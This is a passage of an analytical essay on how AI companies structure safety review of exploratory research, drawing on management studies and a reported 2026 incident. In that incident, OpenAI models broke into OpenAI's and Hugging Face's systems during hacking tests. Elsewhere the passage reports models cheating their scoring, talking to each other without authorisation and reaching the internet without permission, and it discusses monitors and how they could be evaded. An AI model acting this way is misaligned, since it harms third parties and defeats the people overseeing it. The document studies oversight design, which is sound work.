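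The answers also came mainly from one person in each firm, and a cheerful director may rate everything highly. Jansen and colleagues checked this by surveying other managers at 38 of the firms in 2005 and 58 in 2006. Average agreement across measures ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement makes one director's mood a less likely explanation, but a whole management team can share a flattering view of its company. The final sample was also less than 6 per cent of the firms approached, though it resembled the others in size and past performance.

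If the firm-wide incentives that O'Reilly and Tushman recommended do little to connect units, an AI company loses little by excluding reviewers from them. As a possible reason for the weak result on rewards, Jansen and colleagues cite work by Ruth Wageman in which people cooperated better when their tasks depended on one another than when only their rewards did. A researcher and a reviewer who must write a test together have to talk, regardless of how their bonuses are set.

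### Who settles conflicts at the top

Executives still have to settle disputes between the units. Wendy Smith and Michael Tushman proposed a model for doing this in *Managing Strategic Contradictions* (2005). In their model, senior leaders first acknowledge that the company is pursuing two conflicting agendas. They keep the strategy and organisation for the existing product distinct from those for the innovation, then look for ways to connect them. Smith and Tushman argued that either the senior leader or the whole senior team can handle the conflict.

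They and the consultant Andy Binns later studied 12 top management teams. *Paradoxical tension at the top* (2011), a news article on that research, describes two arrangements. In a "hub and spoke" team, the heads of the units deal with the chief executive, who decides the trade-offs. In a "ring" team, the executives decide them together. Companies could succeed with either arrangement. They ran into trouble when executives left the conflict to lower levels of management, because heads of the established business then dismissed new projects as irrelevant or treated them as a threat.

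This work did not study safety review, but both arrangements have consequences for it. In a hub, the head of safety review can speak frankly to the chief executive in private, and the chief executive can decide quickly. But the reviewer's influence then depends on the chief executive's attention, which the heads of research and sales also compete for. In a ring, the other executives hear the reviewer's warning directly and can question it. But they outnumber the reviewer, and most of them run departments that want the work to go ahead.

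Compromise also works better for budgets than for safety. If two departments want the same computing time, the chief executive can give each half. Executives can attach conditions to the eight researchers' experiment, such as a closed computing environment, and sometimes that will be enough. But if the reviewer has correctly found that the environment leaks, running the experiment for half as long won't fix the leak.

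Jansen and colleagues believed that trust among executives lets them debate conflicting demands openly, but their survey's measure of social integration captured harmony rather than debate. One statement in it concerned whether executives were quick to defend each other from outside criticism. Smith, Tushman and Binns wanted constant creative conflict in the senior team. Members of a friendly team may be able to argue well, but they may also defend each other against a reviewer they see as an outsider. An AI company would need executives who trust each other enough that one can call a colleague's experiment unsafe without being excluded afterward.

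### When a separate unit helps

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) gives a more specific reason for separation. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a business school's digest of later research, Gilbert distinguished two ways established firms fail to adapt. Some do not change where they invest (resource rigidity). Others invest in the new field but do not change the processes that use the money (routine rigidity).

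Gilbert argued that when managers see a change as a threat, they commit money quickly but rely even more on familiar procedures to spend it. In a separate unit, managers can treat the change as an opportunity while those at the parent company still see a threat and keep funding the unit. Separation would therefore help most after the company has committed the money, when its old routines are the main obstacle.

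An AI company might behave this way after a rival releases a much better model. Its executives could give the eight researchers ten times their previous computing budget, then require weekly progress on the benchmarks used for the commercial models. The new training method might lower those scores for months before raising them. A separate unit with its own milestones would protect the method from that requirement. But the executives' fear of falling behind, which led them to increase the budget, would probably also make them impatient with safety review.

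FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists one replication of Gilbert's paper, by König and colleagues (2020), and records the outcome as mixed. König and colleagues examined German book retailers and European mobile telecom companies. They found that "threat or opportunity" covers both whether managers expected a gain or a loss and how much control they felt they had. An expected loss released resources only when managers felt a medium level of control. An expected gain could also release resources if managers felt in control, which contradicts Gilbert's claim that a perceived threat is necessary.

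The case for separation held up better. ESCP reports that a separate venture could develop its own identity and a spirit of freedom, which gave its members a sense of gain and control and encouraged them to experiment. This frame of mind is good for exploration but poor for judging danger. If the eight researchers come to see their method as a great opportunity that is under their control, a reviewer in their unit may come to see it the same way.

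### The links in an AI company

Any link that brings information to reviewers can also bring them pressure to approve. The table applies the survey's mechanisms to the eight researchers' experiment and adds a liaison reviewer, who keeps the two departments in touch. Jansen and colleagues discussed liaison staff as a cross-functional interface, though none of their survey statements mentioned one. The entries are inferences about how people in such arrangements would behave.

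| Link | Information it carries to reviewers | Pressure it carries back |
|---|---|---|
| A liaison reviewer attends the researchers' meetings and reports to the review department | Changes of plan, odd results and doubts that nobody has written down | Loyalty to daily companions, and fear of losing their confidence |
| A joint risk meeting takes place before each larger run | The plan, its known hazards and disagreements among the researchers | A room full of people waiting for approval |
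| Researchers and reviewers rotate between departments | How the method works in practice, including its shortcuts | Old friendships, or hopes of a future job in the other department |
| A temporary workgroup studies one hazard | Detailed knowledge of, say, how a model could cheat its own scoring program | Reluctance to reject a safeguard that the reviewers helped to design |
| Reviewers can read the unit's plans and logs directly | Evidence that the researchers did not select for them | Little personal pressure, but so much material that a warning can go unnoticed |
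| The senior team hears research and review together | Release dates and plans for the next experiments | The company's ambitions, voiced by several executives at once |
| People talk informally across departments | Rumours and early worries | The wish to remain liked |
| Executives and reviewers share a bonus tied to company results | Almost none | A financial interest in approval |

A liaison reviewer can learn of a possible problem sooner than a reviewer in another building. Suppose the model's scores suddenly jump in the third week of the experiment, and a researcher jokes over lunch that it has learned to grade itself generously. The liaison hears the joke and can ask to see the scoring program that day. A reviewer in another building may not read about the jump until the end of the month, together with the team's explanation for it. But if the liaison reports every such remark, the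 researchers may stop making them.

The company can reduce that pressure by having the review department set the liaison's pay and promotion, and by giving the liaison a fixed term. March's simulation gives some support for the fixed term, since newcomers helped the simulated organisation by holding beliefs that the others no longer held. But replacing the liaison too often would waste the skill that makes the role useful. A second reviewer who reads the logs but doesn't attend the lunches could give the department another opinion without replacing the liaison.

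A joint risk meeting makes disagreement visible to everyone, but it happens at fixed times, often when the researchers have already booked their computing time. Reviewers who write down their objections before the meeting are less likely to soften them once they see how much everyone wants to start. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is roughly a standing version of such a meeting. Its mix of leaders should bring in knowledge that a small review department lacks, though some of them may run departments with a stake in the decision. A joint meeting can also be a good source of information and still have no power to stop the work.

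When staff rotate between research and review, the direction of the move matters. A researcher who joins the review department knows where a colleague's plan is likely to be vague, which partly solves the problem of reviewers who lack the skill to judge the work. But a reviewer who hopes to join the research team next year has a reason to please its members now. The company could move researchers into review and temporarily bar them from reviewing or rejoining their old team. This would make the posting less attractive to ambitious researchers, so the company might have to reward it with a promotion.

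Temporary workgroups are less intrusive than most of these arrangements, and a company can disband them when the job is done. Jansen and colleagues describe another study by Gilbert, from 2006, in which a newspaper organisation used task forces and mixed teams to help its print and internet units understand each other. If three researchers and two reviewers spend a month designing tests for self-written scoring programs, each side learns what the other means by "cheating", and the research unit keeps its own routines. Someone outside the group should still approve the tests, because its members will struggle to see faults in their own design.

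The head of safety review should present the reviewers' concerns to the senior team in person, with the head of research there to answer. If the head of research summarises those concerns instead, the executives hear a version filtered by the department under review. The meeting also gives the reviewers early notice of the company's plans. If they learn in March that the company wants to use a new method in an autumn model, they can start building tests in April and avoid being blamed for a delay caused by a missing test.

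### Embedded and central reviewers

The surveys and case studies above compare ways of connecting business units. None compares embedding reviewers in teams with placing them in a central department, so they support only limited inferences about that choice.

Separated firms in the survey did not have significantly more informal connectedness, and Jansen and colleagues thought informal relations might be harder to maintain across separate units. They recommended informal ties within the senior team but formal links for sharing information at lower levels. A central review department that relies on researchers to call when something worries them may therefore hear very little, even if everyone is friendly. It needs a liaison, access to the logs or a regular meeting.

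Separate ventures have a strong identity, which is some reason to worry that a reviewer who belongs fully to the exploratory unit would face pressure from it. Asking the researchers to review their own work would be worse. Raisch and colleagues report the criticism that when the same people explore and exploit, they bring the same experience and values to both tasks, which makes it hard for them to explore anything fundamentally different. A researcher who designs an experiment and then judges its risks would have a similar difficulty, and is likely to overlook the same dangers both times.

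Audit, bank risk management and software security would be good places to compare embedded and central reviewers directly, but simply counting the problems each group finds could mislead. Companies may embed reviewers in the teams they consider most dangerous, and those teams would have more problems under any arrangement. An embedded reviewer may also persuade a programmer informally to fix a fault, which then never enters the records. If a central reviewer would have formally reported the same fault a month later, the count would make central review appear to find more.

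A fairer study would randomly assign the two kinds of reviewer to similar teams and follow the work after approval. It would record which faults each reviewer missed, how long each review took, and how often a reviewer withdrew an objection without new evidence. The number of withdrawn objections would come closest to measuring the pressure that researchers put on reviewers through the link between their units. An AI company could start tracking this now by requiring reviewers to record why they withdrew an objection.

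## When exploratory work comes under safety review

A company's rules may require safety reviewers' approval only when a model is about to reach customers. Exploratory projects do most of their work before then, and many never get that far. Reviewers can therefore have no say over an experiment, even if they are independent, skilled and in daily contact with the researchers.

### From experiment to release

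The eight researchers would start with a written plan and a trial on a small model. If the trial went well, they would ask for a longer training run on a larger one. They would test what the model could do as it trained. When testing for dangerous skills, they might switch off some of its safeguards, since they would learn little about whether the model could complete a task if it refused to try. The next stage might be internal deployment, in which colleagues use the model in their own work, a few at first and later whole departments. Release would be the last stage, and the model might never reach it.

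A company can place a safety gate at any of these points.

| Where the gate sits | What a reviewer might ask the eight | What a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | Where will the model's code run, and what could it reach from there? | The whole experiment |
| During training, at set intervals or after an alert | Has the model started to cheat more often since the last check? | The rest of the run, and habits that more training would strengthen |
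| Before a test of dangerous skills | Which safeguards are off, and what is left if the model gets out of the test? | Harm from the test itself |
| Before internal deployment | Which company systems and accounts will the model be able to use? | Damage inside the company, or through it |
| Before wider internal deployment | What went wrong while only a few people used it? | The same fault in many more places |
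| Before release | How might customers misuse it, or be hurt by it? | Harm from the product |

Many companies already promise to test models at more than one stage. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, compared their safety policies and found that they commonly specify when to run evaluations, with examples during training, before deployment and after it. But a test during training works as a gate only if the training waits for the result, or if a bad result obliges somebody to stop.

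*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers do their risk management before the final training run, because this keeps the burden down. Researchers can quickly rewrite a plan if a reviewer objects to it. By the time a model is finished, the company has already paid for it and may have promised it to customers, which gives people there a reason to dismiss objections.

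An early reviewer, however, knows very little. Nobody can tell at the planning stage whether the eight researchers' method will produce a model that fools its own scoring programs, because the experiment is meant to find that out. The reviewer can judge the containment, monitoring and stopping conditions, but has to leave the model's behaviour to a later review. Exploratory work therefore needs at least two reviews, one before it starts and one after there are results to examine. A company could keep the first review short for small models to avoid recreating the queue that pushes teams towards familiar projects.

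### What a gate at release misses

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) objects to release gates on the grounds that testing before deployment does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. It warns that a capable model could sabotage further research or copy itself off the company's hardware. METR compares AI developers with people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, who must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result. It also argues that secrecy makes the problem worse because the public bears a risk it doesn't know about.

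Making reviewers independent can't fix this. A reviewer with a separate salary and a protected budget may be more willing to refuse approval, but if the rule covers only releases, that reviewer never gets to review the eight researchers' experiment.

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, can send requests to other computers even from a laboratory. This weakens the reasonable counterargument that a model in a laboratory has far fewer ways to hurt anyone because it has no customers. That argument was fairly persuasive when models only produced text for a researcher to read.

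Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India shows how easily a company can treat a small trial in one country as something less than a launch, even though the people using it are members of the public. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major new models before their public release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that mixed in answers from an early form of what became GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that it had, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand, though approval came later.

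Internal deployment gives a more encouraging example. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that a limited group of staff used under monitoring. The model repeatedly acted outside the limits staff had set, in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access.

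If OpenAI had waited for the release gate, it would have found these faults much later, possibly after customers had the model. However, OpenAI was assessing its own work, and when the monitor pauses a session, the decision to continue belongs to the employee using the model, who usually wants the task finished.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills, the models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack either company, and they were mostly looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it calls Internal Model 1, which was about the size of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol and which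 OpenAI never meant to release.

There was therefore no release for the rule to block. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards during development, but only once a model reaches the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company first placed a model, Astra, at that level in September. Two months earlier, Internal Model 1, which was never classified as Critical, had broken into another company's servers.

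Most of the usual safeguards were also off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that accompany its products. A heading in the same report says that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company had also built a suitable monitor for internal use, on the long-running model that did ordinary work for its staff. It published its account of that model on 20 July. The next day, in its first statement about the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said that it had intentionally left the production safeguards off during the hacking test. OpenAI was therefore watching the long-running model more closely than the models it had asked to practise break-ins.

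There was a good reason for some of this. METR's list of common policy elements includes evaluations that do not underestimate what a model can do, and a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a measurement of hacking. But a monitor that alerts a person doesn't affect the measurement until somebody intervenes. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company did not monitor the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a problem for any system that reserves its strictest review for the most capable models, because somebody has to estimate capability first, and exploratory models are the hardest to estimate.

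Several people at OpenAI did see signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal service had been compromised, and began repairs |
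| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and to connect its own models with the attack |

The lack of a review gate is only part of the explanation. People examined the activity on 27 June and let it continue, and a formal reviewer might have done the same. Communication seems to have failed between the people who had noticed something and those who had to decide. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen it in May. They fixed the compromised service and restarted the tests.

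A safety review before the restart on 7 July would at least have made someone responsible for collecting what the company already knew. The reviewer could have asked whether the agents had done this before, and could have found the May observation and the June alert. It is harder to say whether the reviewer would have blocked the restart, because OpenAI described the testing as routine, and routine work tends to be approved as a matter of course.

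Earlier gates might have caught other warnings. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as the run went on. A reviewer checking the run weekly could have seen both rates rising. But OpenAI improved its detection methods using what it learned from the incident, so the trend is probably clearer now than it would have been in June.

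A reviewer needs no special knowledge of hacking to ask, before a test begins, how a model can stop when it is stuck. The hacking test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. During the incident, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI concluded that agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

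### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1 and restricted researchers' access to it.

Astra then became a second reason for caution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in the model. It had concluded this the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, while staff ran smaller experiments and gathered more evidence about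 how the models behaved.

Fortune (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. It also reported the company's statement that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. As worded, the two-week pause covered only models that OpenAI meant to deploy, which excluded Internal Model 1. The earlier pause on running code did cover exploratory work.

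#### The 30-minute rule and its cost

The August announcement also described a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

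The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the responders did not see enough reason to stop the run, so it continued. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was mistaken, which they could not have done because it was accurate. The rule still depends on busy staff following an instruction ("expected to pause"), and the research team is among those who receive the alert.

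Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used for the inference (running a model) that it covers. If the eight researchers used 1,000 chips to run their model under this system, monitoring would take about 200 more. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the figure applies to monitored inference rather than to all of OpenAI's computing. The amount is still large enough to cause arguments. If it came out of the researchers' own allocation, they would have a reason to describe their experiment as one that doesn't need monitoring, so the company would do better to supply the computing from a central pool.

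OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it also covers all other inference with tools. The eight researchers' model writes and runs scoring programs, so it would presumably count as using tools, but the requirement would not cover a trial on a smaller model less capable than Sol. Exempting weak models is defensible, but it again depends on correctly judging which models are weak.

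Before August, OpenAI had not monitored every training run that used tools. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that outside evaluators had also found weaknesses in the system. METR said the system must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from OpenAI's own agents.

#### Gates for internal use and training

On 9 September, OpenAI described a mandatory check before Astra can be deployed more broadly inside the company, based on evaluations of whether the model behaves as intended. This is closer to a safety gate than the monitoring is, because wider use has to wait for the result. But it applies late in research, after the model exists and some staff may already be using it.

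The guidelines of 28 September apply earlier, to the training run itself. OpenAI wants the documentation for each frontier run to eventually meet the standard of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to stand up to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour, but the company called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

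The definition also shows how hard it will be to extend safety cases to research. A safety case for an aircraft covers a design that engineers can describe, but the eight researchers' final model does not exist yet, and they want to discover how it will behave. They could honestly argue that the model will stay contained whatever it learns, and list the observations that would lead them to stop the run, but they could not honestly argue that the model will behave well. Since the guidelines call for documentation before *continuing* a run, the researchers could add evidence as training proceeds, which suits exploration better than a single approval at the start.

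#### Stopping a run

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November, describes a central system for putting a refusal into practice. The system connects every research workload in which a model produces output, including the sampling that feeds training and evaluation. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, it halts the model's output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

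The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt. If every target in the August system is met, a run halts within about an hour of a concern surfacing, and nearly all of that time is spent raising the alert and deciding. That is a great improvement on the 22 days between the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. But Control Room would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff on call had decided the run could continue.

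OpenAI's scheme of 18 November sorts its protections into research, internal deployment and external deployment. They include sandboxes and monitoring, alignment tests for internal deployment, and safeguards against misuse at scale after release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, training now takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In that case, staff don't have to agree that the alert is serious before the work stops.

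Automatic stops work best for boundaries that a machine can check, such as whether a model is connected to the internet. People will still have to judge whether the eight researchers' model has begun to write dishonest scoring programs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors who will work on site and independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. This combines embedded work with independent employment, which looked attractive for the eight researchers, although evaluating the monitoring is a different job from approving an experiment.

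Together, the changes moved review to well before release. But most of them control how research runs, and fewer set conditions it must meet before it starts. An exploratory team at OpenAI would have worked under much closer observation in November 2026 than in May. Whether anyone outside the team had to agree to its plan would have depended mainly on how far the September guidelines had become binding.

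### How far the rules reach

OpenAI made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them, so it matters what the law requires. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, has the more direct provision on internal use. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

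The word "extensively" is vague, but a capability test by a handful of researchers is probably not extensive use. The Act doesn't define internal use either, so it is unclear whether a training run counts. The Act applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The Act also leaves approval to the company, so a developer that describes a weak procedure and follows it may be complying.

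The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers development in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, with lighter evaluations at points they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation. They also agree to proceed with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. On paper, signing makes continued training depend on a safety check, though the company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable.

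The Act may not cover exploratory work. It exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, and its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes may stay outside the rules if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. The Code's commitments about development therefore fit a model intended for customers fairly well, but they may not apply to one like Internal Model 1, which was never going to be sold. California's duty on internal use doesn't depend on plans for release, so it seems more likely than the Code to cover such a model, provided the model is large enough.

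OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how the company plans to satisfy both sets of rules. It covers models that OpenAI deploys externally and, in some cases, internal models. It says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development, which permits early assessment but does not commit OpenAI to it. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the document, it said that the Preparedness Framework included internal practices beyond what the law requires. The company's stricter commitments for research models are therefore mostly voluntary.

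| Rule | During development | During internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No separate gate for training | The company must explain how it manages catastrophic risk, and must report summaries to the state |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories assess risk at preset points and continue only if they find it acceptable | The same test, but purely internal models may fall outside the AI Act |
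| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards required at the Critical level | The same safeguards, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Assessment may take place | Covers some internal models |
| OpenAI's controls since August 2026 | Monitoring of training and tests with tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Monitoring of Astra with tools, and a gate before its wider use |

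None of these rules would clearly have required anyone outside the research group to approve the July hacking test in advance. The EU Code's wording comes closest, but it is doubtful that the Code applied, because the model was a research prototype.

### Separate exploratory units at AI companies

Two recent units show how differently such rules can affect exploratory work. Meta set up TBD Lab in 2025 as a small group within its Superintelligence Labs to build the company's most advanced models. In January 2026, Anthropic expanded its Labs team to develop experimental products around its Claude models. TBD Lab trains models, while Anthropic Labs mostly looks for new uses for them, so only TBD Lab closely resembles the eight researchers' unit.

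Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, some months before TBD Lab existed, so this version doesn't mention the lab. It applies to advanced models, whichever team builds them, so its wording covers a frontier model from TBD Lab. It committed Meta to stop developing a model that reached its critical level of risk and not to release one at the high level. But Meta can only keep the promise to stop if somebody tests for the critical level during development, and because the framework is written around models, it doesn't settle whether the lab's own staff or someone else should do that testing.

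Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also attaches its main requirements to models and their capabilities. This suits Labs less well, because a Labs team might take a version of Claude that has already passed review and give it access to a user's email, bank account and browser. The same model could then do harm that its reviewers had no reason to consider. A rule that starts a review only when a new model appears could miss this, unless the company also treats a large increase in a model's access as a reason for a new review.

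The same gap could also affect the eight researchers. They might work for months with small models, none capable enough to fall under a frontier framework, and then apply the finished method to the company's largest model in one step. A company that wants to review exploratory work in time could require approval for that step, and for any experiment that lets a model write its own tasks, run code on shared machines or operate with its normal safeguards off. The team would know before starting whether its work involves any of these, without having to guess how capable the model will turn out to be.

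## Who has the power to stop the work

OpenAI's published rules leave decisions about severe risk to its chief executive, but the staff on call let the hacking test continue on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Formal authority is the right on paper to make a decision, and real authority is actual control over it. A company can give a safety reviewer formal authority in an afternoon by rewriting a policy. Real authority takes longer because it depends on what the reviewer knows and on whether anyone acts when the reviewer objects.

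### Why an uninformed boss approves

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent) who will carry out one project or none. They have at least three projects to choose from, which look identical at first. Each project would affect the boss's profit and the subordinate's private benefits, such as new skills, better career prospects or an easier job. At least one project would be very bad for the boss, and at least one for the subordinate. If they do nothing, both get zero.

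Both people then investigate. Each learns either everything about the projects or nothing, and can improve the odds by spending more effort. When the boss has formal authority, their expected payoffs are:

u_P = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)

u_A = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u_P, u_A | Expected payoff of the boss and of the subordinate |
| E, e | Chance that the boss learns what the projects are worth, and the same chance for the subordinate |
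| B | Profit to the boss from the boss's favourite project |
| b | Private benefit to the subordinate from the subordinate's favourite project |
| α | Share of B that the boss can expect if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead (above 0, at most 1) |
| β | Share of b that the subordinate can expect if the boss's favourite goes ahead (above 0, at most 1) |
| g_P(E), g_A(e) | Cost of the effort each puts into learning, which rises ever more steeply |

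With probability E, the boss is informed and picks the project worth B to the boss. If the boss is uninformed, the subordinate is informed with probability e and proposes their own favorite project. The boss approves it and gets αB on average. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

An uninformed boss has a good reason to approve the subordinate's favourite project. Their interests overlap at least a little, so that project is worth something to the boss on average. Refusing everything brings zero, and choosing another project at random could mean choosing the very bad one. The boss could overrule the subordinate at any time but has no reason to. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in these cases the subordinate has the real authority.

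Suppose the eight researchers propose projects to a research director who can refuse them. In this invented example, B is 100, α is 0.6, and the researchers are informed 80 per cent of the time and the director 20 per cent. The director then makes the real choice in 20 per cent of cases, the researchers make it in 64 per cent, and nothing happens in 16 per cent. The director's expected payoff, before subtracting effort, is 20 + 38.4 = 58.4.

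With the same numbers, the director's formal authority is worth little. If the director gave that authority to the researchers and everyone worked as hard as before, the outcome would change only when both sides were informed and wanted different projects. The director's expected loss is E·e·(1 − α)·B, which comes to 6.4. If the director were informed 70 per cent of the time, the loss would be 22.4, so the right to refuse would be worth three and a half times as much.

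The boss's effort also depends on the subordinate. One more percentage point of E is worth (1 − αe)·B/100 to the boss, or 0.52 with the numbers above. If the researchers were informed 95 per cent of the time and α rose to 0.9, it would be worth only about 0.15. A director with a capable and trusted team therefore has less reason to check its work. This is efficient most of the time but dangerous when the trust is misplaced. Checking also has a drawback in the model, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule has less reason to investigate.

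Aghion and Tirole assume in their model that the subordinate's favourite project is good for the boss on average, but a safety reviewer who fears a rare disaster may not believe that. Suppose that 95 per cent of experiments like the one the eight propose are harmless and gain the company 1 each, while the other 5 per cent each lose it L. Approving them all gains an average of 0.95 − 0.05L per experiment, so a reviewer who can't tell which are dangerous should approve everything if L is below 19 and refuse everything if it is above. A company would probably replace a reviewer who refused everything, so I expect uninformed reviewers to approve more often than they refuse.

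A subordinate gains real authority when the boss is overloaded, since a boss responsible for too many activities cannot learn much about any of them. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they did nothing until it arrived. A safety reviewer who first hears of a model in the week of its release is in much the same position. Splitting the power to intervene among several superiors also weakens it, particularly if they must all agree, so a committee that can stop a training run only by unanimous vote will rarely stop one.

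A stronger veto can also mean that the reviewer hears less. Aghion and Tirole show that when a subordinate's aims differ enough from the boss's, the subordinate may share less with a boss who has formal authority, for fear of how the boss will use the information. When their aims are close, the boss's authority may encourage communication instead. The eight researchers might speak less freely to a colleague who can end their experiment than to one who only gives advice.

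### Decision rights at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group dependent on the leaders it advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, whose one-year terms it can renew. Leadership can also make decisions without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

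The group does have some formal authority over smaller questions. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, and it can ask for deeper testing before making a recommendation. But its work centres on deployments. OpenAI promises to pick a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. The eight researchers' experiment would therefore reach the group only if someone had already predicted that it was dangerous.

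The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's leadership. It became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

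Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit that oversees the company. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow it to require safety measures, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy report critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee formally requested two delays and that its questions delayed other models. He also testified that nobody pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee has real authority over releases, though the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

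The committee's control over research is harder to judge. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though such staff may exist. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from closed test environments when the Hugging Face attack began, or how broadly OpenAI interprets the "safety and security" decisions that the committee may control. In September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nearly everyone who might overrule the company also helped to run it.

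Even a well-staffed committee would be several steps from the experiment. A worrying result from the eight researchers' model would pass from the team to the advisory group, then to the leadership, and then to the committee. If, for illustration, people passed on 80 per cent of warnings at each of these three handovers, the committee would hear about half of the warnings. The other half would stop with people who had no formal right to accept the risk.
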